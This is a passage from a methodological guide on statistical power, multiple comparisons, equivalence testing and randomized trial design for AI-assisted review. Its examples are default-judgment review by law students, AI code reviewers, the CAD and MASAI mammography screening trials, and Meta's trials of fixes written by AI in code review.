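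6. Repeat the simulation with no true benefit. About 5% of runs should be significant, and a much higher share means that the analysis produces too many false positives.

With 1,000 simulation runs, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The assumptions matter more than this error, so researchers should try several sets of them. In the crossed version of the constructed example, with ten reviewers and 60 buggy changes, the estimated gain had a standard error of 3.9 points, which gives a power of roughly 97% if the true gain is 15 points, 73% if it is 10 and 25% if it is 5.

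### Law students reviewing default judgments

When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a US court can issue a default judgment, ruling for the company that sued. Staff first check that the company's documents meet the legal requirements, and at the Superior Court of Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that marks whether each requirement is met and quotes the relevant passages.

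In one study, researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without an AI assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student was to review 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The reference labels were majority verdicts from three other law students. With the assistant, average accuracy across seven requirements rose by 5.3 percentage points (*p* = 0.0001) and the time per requirement fell by 26%.

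The table breaks the accuracy figure down into recall and false alarm rates, calculated from the published results by counting each requirement in each review as one item. Each arm had 1,428 items, of which 89 were defective.

| | Unassisted | Assisted | Marking every item satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 94% | 94% |
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) | 0 |
| Sound items wrongly flagged | about 11% | about 6% | 0% |
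| Time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds | – |

So few items were defective that someone who approved everything unread would have been as accurate as the assisted students. The assistance still helped, since it increased recall and roughly halved false alarms. But most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, and the evidence on recall is much weaker.

Six of the eight additional defects caught with assistance concerned a single requirement, that the company must not ask for more in its request for judgment than in its original complaint. Recall for this requirement rose from 11 of 18 defective reviews (61%, exact interval 36% to 83%) without assistance to 17 of 18 (94%, exact interval 73% to 99.9%) with it. For all the other requirements together, the number caught rose only from 56 to 58 out of 71.

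Worledge and colleagues write that the changes in recall for this requirement and two others reflect only one or two cases. That fits the other two, where the totals differ by two reviews and one review, but here the difference is six. Several students may have reviewed the same file, so that the six reviews came from one or two files, or the statement may be wrong about this requirement. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, reported a similar rise, from 11 to 18 out of 19, and did not attribute it to one or two cases.

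The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many files the six extra catches came from. If they came from six files and no file went the other way, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.03. If they came from two files, the p-value would be 0.5.

The number of reviews is also puzzling, because 66 students with 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, or about 396 per arm, but the analysis covers only 204 per arm. The analysis pairs assisted and unassisted reviews, so it may have left out unpaired reviews, but the paper doesn't say so. Lack of time seems an unlikely reason, because unassisted students averaged less than six minutes per case. The earlier version had 217 reviews per arm, and the later removal of 12 test cases probably explains the drop to 204.

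The paper mentions no adjustment for having several reviews from the same student. The main result would probably remain statistically significant after such an adjustment, because the analysis includes only about six reviews per student. Even if a fifth of the variation in the paired comparison came from differences between students, the p-value for accuracy would rise only to about 0.006. The results for single requirements would be more likely to lose significance.

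When time ran out, the study's website marked unfinished items as satisfied, so every unfinished defective item counted as a miss. Unassisted students were slower and so probably left more items unfinished, which would make assistance appear to improve recall more than it did. But about 94% of items really were satisfied, so the rule may also have raised the unassisted students' accuracy and made the gain in accuracy look smaller. The rule probably affected few reviews, since average times were well below the limit. Reporting the number of unfinished items in each arm would show how much the rule could have affected the results.

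### Three runs on each of eight cases

Kwon shows how repeated runs can make a small sample look larger. The study tested AI code reviewers, with no human reviewers, on eight pieces of code with planted defects. It ran each version of the AI reviewer three times on every piece, which gave 24 results per version. A version that reviewed the code twice per run found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a version that reviewed it once. Treating all the runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017.

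However, the three runs on a case usually agreed. Four versions were each run three times on eight cases, and in 21 of the 32 sets, all three runs found the defect or all three missed it. Kwon therefore used an *exact permutation test* with the case as the unit. If the two versions were equally good, the difference on each case would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test counts how many of the possible combinations of directions give a total difference at least as large as the one observed.

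The two versions tied on three cases, and the double review did better on the other five. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of directions, and only the two in which all five favour the same version are as extreme as this result. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625. If only five cases differed, extra runs could not bring it below 0.05. At least six cases would have to differ, all in the same direction.

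Chance differences between runs were also large. Two versions received identical instructions for their first review, yet one found 15 defects and the other 20. The second review added only two defects to the 20, so most of the gap between 22 and 14 did not come from reviewing twice. Kwon concludes that the design could not have detected a moderate effect and estimates that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 cases.

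### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

In a small study, only a large estimate can be statistically significant. If the true effect is small, any significant estimate therefore exaggerates it, and may even have the wrong sign. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls these *Type M* (magnitude) and *Type S* (sign) errors.

One of their examples is a survey that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Evidence on how little voters shift during campaigns suggested a true difference of 2 points at most. If the true difference were 2 points, a study like this would get a significant result only 6% of the time. Its significant estimates would be 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

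The smallest version of the constructed example, with its standard error of 8.9 points, has a similar problem. If the true gain in recall were 5 points, about 9% of such studies would find a significant difference. The significant estimates would average about 21 points in absolute value, and about one in 15 of them would wrongly suggest that assistance lowered recall.

*Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) simulated a design closer to a crossed reviewer study, with 40 participants who each read 16 items. With the small effect it assumed, significant estimates were about five times too large on average, and 6% had the wrong sign. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median power of randomized trials is 13%. At that power, significant results overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

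These errors shrink quickly as power rises. According to *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016), wrong signs become negligible once power exceeds about 30%, but the average exaggeration can still be 1.4-fold at 50% power. At 80% power, Gelman and Carlin calculate an exaggeration of 12%.

*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) explains that exaggerated estimates can also make the next study too small. If the organisers took the 21-point gain at face value, they would plan to detect a rise in recall from 50% to 71%, which would take 84 buggy cases per arm. Detecting the true rise, from 50% to 55%, would take 1,565 per arm. With only 84, they would probably miss it and might wrongly conclude that the original benefit had disappeared.

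Calculations of Type S and Type M errors require a guess about the true effect, and that guess should come from outside the study. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations are of limited use for designing studies or interpreting results. It suggests correcting estimates for bias instead, or reporting the *critical effect size*, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. In the small example, the critical effect size is about 17 points, so readers can see that the study could not have detected a modest benefit. Calculating it requires no guess about the true effect, but it doesn't show how much a significant estimate is likely to exaggerate that effect.

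### Many outcomes, subgroups and early looks

A study with many comparisons will probably find something significant by chance. If assistance had no effect on any of seven independent outcomes, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 30%. With 20 outcomes it would be 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. *Holm's method* multiplies the smallest p-value by that number, the next smallest by one less, and so on, which gives the same protection against false positives with more power. Kwon made four comparisons, so Holm's method raises the smallest p-value from 0.0625 to 0.25. It raises the original 0.017 to 0.068, so the result would not have been significant even if all the runs had been independent.

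The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false positives among significant results instead of the chance of any false positive. Worledge and colleagues applied it to the seven requirements and found significant gains in accuracy for three. The requirement with the large rise in recall was not one of them, because its accuracy barely changed.

Comparing gains between subgroups takes far more data than estimating the overall gain. Suppose half the reviewers are novices and half are experts. The difference between the two groups' gains has twice the standard error of the overall gain, so detecting a difference as large as the overall gain takes four times the sample, and detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times the sample. Finding a significant gain among novices but not among experts does not show that the two groups' gains differ.

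Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they are significant is another kind of multiple comparison. If the assistance has no effect, five evenly spaced checks at the 0.05 level give about a 14% chance of a false positive. The estimated effect also tends to be too high when a study stops this way. Researchers who want the option to stop early can use a stricter threshold, such as 0.016 at each of five checks. Lin recommends fixing both the stopping rule and the plan for multiple comparisons in advance.

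*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. This would reduce false positives, but distinguishing 60% recall from 70% would then require 604 buggy cases per arm instead of 356. If researchers kept the same sample size, power would fall and significant results would be more exaggerated.

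### When a mixed-effects model will not fit

With few reviewers, the software that fits a mixed-effects model may fail to *converge*, meaning that it cannot find a stable set of estimates. Recchia and colleagues had this problem. The software may also have too little data to measure how much the benefit of AI assistance varies between reviewers, and so estimate that it does not vary at all.

Researchers often remove random effects until the model runs, but leaving out the random slopes usually makes the interval too narrow. They should therefore choose a fallback before they see the data. One option is to calculate a single gain for each reviewer and run a *t*-test on those gains. With ten reviewers, this test correctly has only ten observations. It generalizes to other reviewers but treats the cases as fixed.

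Some studies instead use cluster-robust standard errors, which adjust an ordinary regression for similarity within groups. Lin warns against the conventional ones when there are few groups and recommends bias-corrected methods.

### No significant difference, equivalence and non-inferiority

Finding no significant difference does not show that two protocols perform equally well. To show that, researchers must first choose a *margin*, the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. They can then use an *equivalence test* to check whether the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions. With a *non-inferiority test*, they check only whether any shortfall in the new protocol's performance is smaller than the margin. This suits a protocol whose main advantage is speed or lower cost.

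The margin should reflect the consequences of a difference. Suppose a new protocol saves 50 hours of reviewing per 1,000 changes, 50 of which have bugs, and each missed bug adds 20 hours of work. The time saved would offset 2.5 additional missed bugs, or 5 percentage points of recall, so the margin is 5 points.

Suppose a crossed study with ten reviewers and 60 buggy changes finds that recall is 1 point lower with the new protocol, with a standard error of 3.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 8.6 points lower to 6.6 points higher. The difference is not significant, but the interval includes losses greater than 5 points, so the study has not shown non-inferiority either.

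To have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority when the protocols are equally good, the study would need a standard error of about 1.8 points. With ten reviewers and the variation assumed earlier, the standard error could not fall below 2.2 points however many cases they judged, so the organisers would need more reviewers. If all verdicts were independent and recall were 70% in both arms, the non-inferiority test would need 1,319 buggy cases per arm and an equivalence test would need 1,439.

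Worledge and colleagues used an equivalence test to check their assistant for bias. They changed defendants' names to ones that suggest different races and genders, and compared the AI's accuracy on 155 cases. All the average differences were significantly smaller than a margin of 2 points. The test covered only the AI's recommendations, not the verdicts of people who used them.

### Partial pooling, permutation tests and preregistration

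*Bayesian* methods combine the data with a *prior*, which describes how plausible different values were beforehand. With a uniform prior, catching three errors out of six gives a 95% interval of 18% to 82%, close to the Wilson interval. Bayesian methods help more with clustered data, where *partial pooling* treats the effects for different reviewers or requirements as draws from a common distribution and moves the estimates towards the average, as empirical Bayes shrinkage does.

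Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered data and found that only a Bayesian model of this kind had close to the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favoured it somewhat, because they drew the data from the same distributions that the model assumed. When they changed those distributions, the Bayesian methods generally still did at least as well as those based on a normal approximation.

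With few groups, partial pooling depends heavily on the assumed spread of the effects. In the default-judgment study, recall rose by 33 points for one requirement and by about 9 points over all defects. Partial pooling would reduce the 33-point gain to about 20 points if the true gains varied between requirements with a standard deviation of 10 points, and to about 13 if the standard deviation were 5. Only five requirements had defects, too few to tell which spread is right, so researchers should report results under several priors for the spread.

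Exact permutation tests don't require a prior or normally distributed data, but they can't make up for a small sample. With three reviewers in each arm, there are only 20 ways to divide the six people, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. The test also requires that the results would be equally likely if the arms were swapped. Kwon notes that the AI reviewers ran at different times and that the analysis kept only the last successful run for each result, either of which could violate this condition.

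*Preregistration* means recording the hypotheses, outcomes and analysis before collecting data. It makes selective reporting easier to spot, but it does not make a small sample more informative, and the recorded analysis can be wrong. Kwon's original analysis, for example, treated repeated runs as independent. Kwon later changed the analysis and reported both p-values so that readers could see the effect.

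A plan also has to be complete before the results arrive. Kwon found that the final scoring rules for one arm were dated four minutes after scoring began, and that the earlier versions were lost. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that an independent party check that a plan is complete and dated before data collection starts.

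## From controlled studies to trials in real work: mammography and code review

Reviewers in a controlled study judge cases that researchers picked, using a tool they know is being tested. A gain measured this way may shrink in daily work, where errors are rarer, time is shorter and nobody checks how reviewers use the tool. Breast screening has the longest record of tests in both settings. The first detection software for mammograms did well in some reader studies but performed below expectations in clinics. A newer AI system has done well in a large randomized trial of ordinary screening.

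### Computer-aided detection in mammography

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks suspicious places on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. US regulators approved it in 1998, and early reader studies were promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, first without CAD and then with it. Earlier readers had passed all 120 as negative, but 31 of the women developed cancer within two years. Recall on those 31 rose from 32.2% without CAD to 42.1% with it. US clinics eventually used the software for more than 70% of screening mammograms, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*.

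Studies of ordinary practice were much less favourable. Fenton and colleagues (2007) analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. After adoption, the false alarm rate at those seven rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and precision fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, according to figures in NEJM Clinician. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that the biopsy rate rose by 19.7% but doctors found cancer no more often.

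A larger study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015), covered 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. They read 495,818 digital mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* quotes the study's recall as 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and its false alarm rates as 8.4% and 8.6%. *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography* (England and Jiang, 2015) points out that radiologists who worked both ways had lower recall when they used CAD.

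Neither study was randomized. Fenton and colleagues compared the same facilities before and after they adopted CAD, but other things may have changed at the same time. Lehman and colleagues compared the same radiologists with and without CAD, which removes differences in skill but not differences between the women they screened. Still, a ten-point gain in recall like the one in the reader study would probably have shown up in the results.

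CAD looked better as a replacement for a second radiologist. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomized trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one radiologist with CAD could match two without it. A systematic review cited in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* found no difference in recall between these two arrangements. Adding CAD to a single radiologist raised recall in most of the studies the review covered, but also led radiologists to call more women back for further tests.

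### Why the gain did not carry over

About 26% of the mammograms in the reader study came from women who developed cancer, compared with 0.5% in the clinic data of Fenton and colleagues. Suppose CAD marks something on 80% of mammograms with cancer and on half of the healthy ones. In the reader study, about 36% of marked mammograms would show cancer, so the marks would deserve attention. In a clinic, only about 0.8% would. *Breast Imaging* notes that rejecting so many false marks reduces radiologists' confidence in the software. People are also less willing to flag anything when what they are looking for is rare, as described earlier.

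The choice of cancers probably favoured CAD too. Earlier readers had passed all 31 as normal, which left CAD more room to help than an ordinary mix of cancers would. And because everyone read unaided first, some of the gain may have come from looking twice.

Radiologists in a study also know that someone will score them. If this makes them more careful both with and without CAD, it need not bias the comparison. It does matter if they consider every CAD mark in the study but skip most marks on a busy day in the clinic. There is little direct evidence on this. The experiment by Evans and colleagues can't isolate the effect of being observed, because cancers were also much more common in its laboratory session than in the clinic.

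Radiologists in the clinic could have ignored the software's marks, which would leave recall unchanged, or trusted the software too much. Too much trust could lower recall, if they were less careful when it marked nothing, or raise false alarms, if they followed up too many marks. The lower recall among radiologists who worked both with and without the software is consistent with their being less careful, and the extra biopsies are consistent with following up false marks. Averages alone can't confirm either explanation.

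### The Swedish screening trial

The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported arm, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring below 10, about 92%, and two read the rest. Radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first looking at the mammogram without them.

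*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the main results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the detection and workload figures. The numbers of cancers between screenings are calculated from the published rates.

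| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported arm needed 44% fewer readings, as in the interim results. The researchers counted readings rather than hours, so the time saved could be more or less than 44%.

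Because the new protocol used much less of radiologists' time, the trial mainly aimed to show that it was not unacceptably worse than standard reading (non-inferiority). Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, weighed the saved work against missed cancers and set the margin at 20% more cancers between screenings. The AI-supported arm had 12% fewer, with an interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the margin, so the trial showed non-inferiority. It did not show that AI support reduces cancers between screenings, since the 12% difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41).

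Detection also seemed to improve during the trial. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than standard screening among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones gives about 57% more among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to use the AI and trusted it more, but the change between the two periods could also be due to chance (*p* is about 0.16).

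### Why cancers between screenings are the better outcome

A *substitute outcome* is one that researchers measure because it is easier or quicker to observe than the outcome they care about. The number of cancers found at screening is a substitute for preventing serious illness. It can be misleading because of *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A protocol that finds many harmless cancers will have a high detection rate, but the women with those cancers will gain nothing and may undergo unnecessary treatment.

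A cancer diagnosed between screenings has usually grown or caused symptoms, so finding more harmless cancers at screening does not improve this measure. These cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis. But not all of them are reviewers' errors. According to Lång and colleagues, only about 20–30% show highly suspicious signs when experts look back at the previous mammogram. Others may have been invisible or have grown quickly.

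Recall is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers diagnosed before the next screening. In MASAI, most of the improvement in recall came from the extra detections. If the AI-supported arm had found its 338 cancers but had as many cancers between screenings as the other arm, recall would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%. It would have risen even if all 76 extra cancers had been harmless.

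Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI-supported arm and 355 in the standard-screening arm. Random assignment should have given the two arms similar numbers of women with cancer, so the 65 extra diagnoses need an explanation. Some may be due to chance. AI-supported screening may also have found cancers that standard screening would find at the next round, which could allow earlier treatment, or cancers that would never have caused harm. If earlier detection is the explanation, the AI-supported arm should have fewer cancers at later rounds.

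The types of cancer found give mixed evidence of benefit. Hernström and colleagues stress that the AI-supported arm found no more lowest-grade cases of the most common early, non-invasive cancer, the cases most associated with overdiagnosis. It also found more small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and finding these early could be valuable. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which generally grows slowly.

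### A trial of a workflow

MASAI changed the number of radiologists who read each mammogram, what they knew before they looked, what marks they could see and what instructions they followed. Radiologists were told to call back women in the highest 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial compared two whole protocols, so it can't show how much the marks alone improved reading. Measuring that would take further arms, such as one with a single radiologist and no AI, or one with risk scores but no marks.

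The scores may have mattered as much as the marks. In the interim results, screening found cancer in one in 14 women with a score of 10, compared with about one in 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to flag mammograms more readily when they knew the risk was high and less readily when they knew it was low. Sorting cases this way may offset the effect of rarity in the group with most of the cancers, which the old CAD marks did not do. The newer software may also be more accurate, so the contrast with CAD does not prove that the workflow made the difference.

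Radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women whom the AI placed in the highest-risk group, so they did not defer to it completely. The total number of false alarms hardly changed.

The trial's results are more convincing than those of a reader study for several reasons. It took place in ordinary screening, and only 0.2% of women opted out. Each radiologist rolled a die before a session to decide which arm's mammograms to read, so they couldn't choose the easier work. The software failed on 342 mammograms in the AI-supported arm, which were then read in the standard way. The researchers still counted those women in that arm, so the result includes the failures that a clinic adopting the system would face.

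However, all the reading took place at one centre, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one brand of mammography machine and one AI system. Even with a very large number of women, the trial cannot show how well the protocol would work with other radiologists.

### Meta's trials of AI-written fixes

Trials in software companies can enrol people quickly because the review system can assign arms and record times automatically. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* describes two randomized trials at Meta in late 2024. When a reviewer commented on a code change, OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted a fix for the author to accept or ignore. The control arm had no AI-written fixes. Meta called these safety trials because they were meant to check that the tool did not slow reviews down.

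In the first trial, reviewers saw the fixes too, and reviews took longer. Engineers said they felt obliged to check any fix written in response to their own comment. Meta withdrew the tool and ran a second trial in which fixes were collapsed on the reviewer's screen but fully visible to the author.

| Change compared with no AI fixes | Fixes visible to reviewers | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
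| Time waiting for or under review | +5.5% (*p* = 0.029) | +0.4% (*p* = 0.86) |
| Time reviewers spent looking | +6.7% (*p* < 0.001) | +1.2% (*p* = 0.66) |
| Time from publication to closure | +3.0% (*p* = 0.095) | +0.3% (*p* = 0.67) |

Authors applied fixes for 10.5% of the comments that called for a code change, about the same as the 10.7% before. The redesign seems to have kept the benefit for authors while removing the burden on reviewers.

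The evidence that it removed the whole burden is weaker than the paper suggests. The published *p*-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −4% to +7% for the change in time reviewers spent looking in the second trial, so a slowdown as large as the one in the first trial is barely possible. The paper also does not report whether Meta randomized engineers or code changes. If it randomized engineers, the *t*-tests should have accounted for each engineer contributing many reviews, and the true uncertainty is greater.

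Neither trial measured defects. Part of the extra time in the first trial went into checking AI-written code, and some of those checks may have caught bad fixes. Collapsing the fixes could have removed useful checks along with the delay.

Meta later gave all its engineers two better models, one after the other, without a control arm. The share of comments that led to an applied fix rose to 16.1% and then 19.7%. The better models are a likely reason, especially as they had done better in offline tests, but comparing different months can't rule out the effects of other changes.

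### What observational studies of code review leave open

He and colleagues followed one company over a longer period. The share of code changes reviewed by a person fell, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Yet the company did not reverse more of its changes, and soon after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

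These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues conclude, but they do not show that automated review catches as many errors as people did. The shift reached the whole company at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Reversals also depend on someone noticing a problem. If people examine less code, more bugs may get through review while fewer are noticed.

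A system at Meta shows how two substitute outcomes can support different conclusions. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI summarised what a change was meant to do, scored how far the code had strayed from that aim and highlighted the parts that most needed attention. Engineers could then vouch for their own eligible changes and merge them without a colleague reviewing them first. Nobody has traced a defect to these changes, but engineers reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes.

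Neither figure is enough to establish whether self-review is safe. A rate of 0.33% could be a single reversal among about 300 changes, so the difference may be due to chance. Zero known defects is also weak evidence unless we know how thoroughly people looked for them. Authors chose whether to use the new process, and only some changes were eligible, so a comparison with ordinary changes could be biased in either direction.

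The same problem affects the study's evidence that AI feedback improved code. Between versions, authors who saw the score for straying from the aim reduced it by 5.8 points more than other authors did. But the authors who saw the score had chosen to use the new interface. The reported *p*-value of 0.026 is also one-sided, and the usual two-sided value is about 0.05.

The share of comments that developers act on is another substitute outcome. Maddila and colleagues cite a study by Cihan and colleagues in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but code changes took longer to close. We can't tell whether the delay was worthwhile without knowing how many comments identified real faults.

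### What carries over to AI oversight

A trial should randomize the unit that the protocol acts on. MASAI's protocol sorted individual mammograms, so it made sense to randomize them individually. An AI code reviewer may also change a team's habits or free up time for other reviews. If individual code changes were randomized, some of this effect would spill over into the unassisted arm and bias the estimate of the benefit. Randomizing whole teams avoids this problem but requires more data. With 100 changes per team and an intraclass correlation of 0.02, the design effect is about 3, so the trial would need about three times as many changes as with individual randomization.

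Researchers should analyse every case in its assigned arm, including cases where the AI failed or the reviewer switched it off. Otherwise, a helpful tool could look harmful if reviewers used it mainly for difficult code changes. Keeping people in their assigned arm can be hard, as METR found with developers who avoided working without AI, so researchers should also report how often people departed from it.

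Reviewers usually can't be blinded, because they can see whether they have assistance, but the people who judge the outcome often can be. When software fails, the person deciding whether a reviewer should have caught the fault should not know which arm reviewed the change. MASAI confirmed cancers using tissue samples and a cancer registry, which leaves less room for expectations to influence the result.

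Measuring escaped errors is the most important of these practices and the hardest to transfer from mammography to AI oversight. A missed cancer that matters will usually grow until someone diagnoses it. But a missed bug may sit in code that nobody runs, a false claim in a report may never be checked, and a flaw in AI-written safety research may mislead everyone who reads it. The errors that do surface may also be the easiest to notice.

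Auditing a random sample of the work accepted in both arms is a partial remedy. In the constructed example, with bugs in 5% of changes, 25 bugs per 1,000 changes escape unassisted reviewers and 17.5 escape assisted ones. If the audit finds 80% of these escaped bugs, it will find bugs in 2.0% and 1.4% of all changes. Distinguishing these rates with 80% power would take about 7,300 changes per arm, even if all were independent, and thorough audits on that scale would be expensive. The auditors should not rely on the same AI as the assisted reviewers, because they would tend to miss the same bugs as those reviewers.

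Planting errors in live work takes fewer cases, but the organisers must remove any that reviewers miss before harm results. Neither method is likely to provide enough rare but disastrous errors, so a trial can show only how well the protocol handles more common ones.

Medical reporting standards are easier to adopt. CONSORT-AI extends the standard checklist for randomized trials to those that test AI. Researchers following it state which version of the AI they used, how people obtained and used its output, and what errors it made. DECIDE-AI covers smaller, earlier studies in live clinical settings and emphasizes how people work with the system. A report on an oversight trial should also state the unit of randomization, the rule for combining verdicts, how often the AI under review was wrong, and how thoroughly anyone searched for errors that escaped review.

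Naming the version is especially important because AI systems change before long trials finish. MASAI enrolled its first woman in 2021 and published its main result in 2026. Lång and colleagues planned to store the mammograms to run newer software on them later. Oversight researchers could save their cases and test new assistants on them, but this would not show how reviewers respond to the new advice. The AI system under review will also have changed and may make different errors, so a team that relies on an old trial needs to repeat at least part of it on current work.
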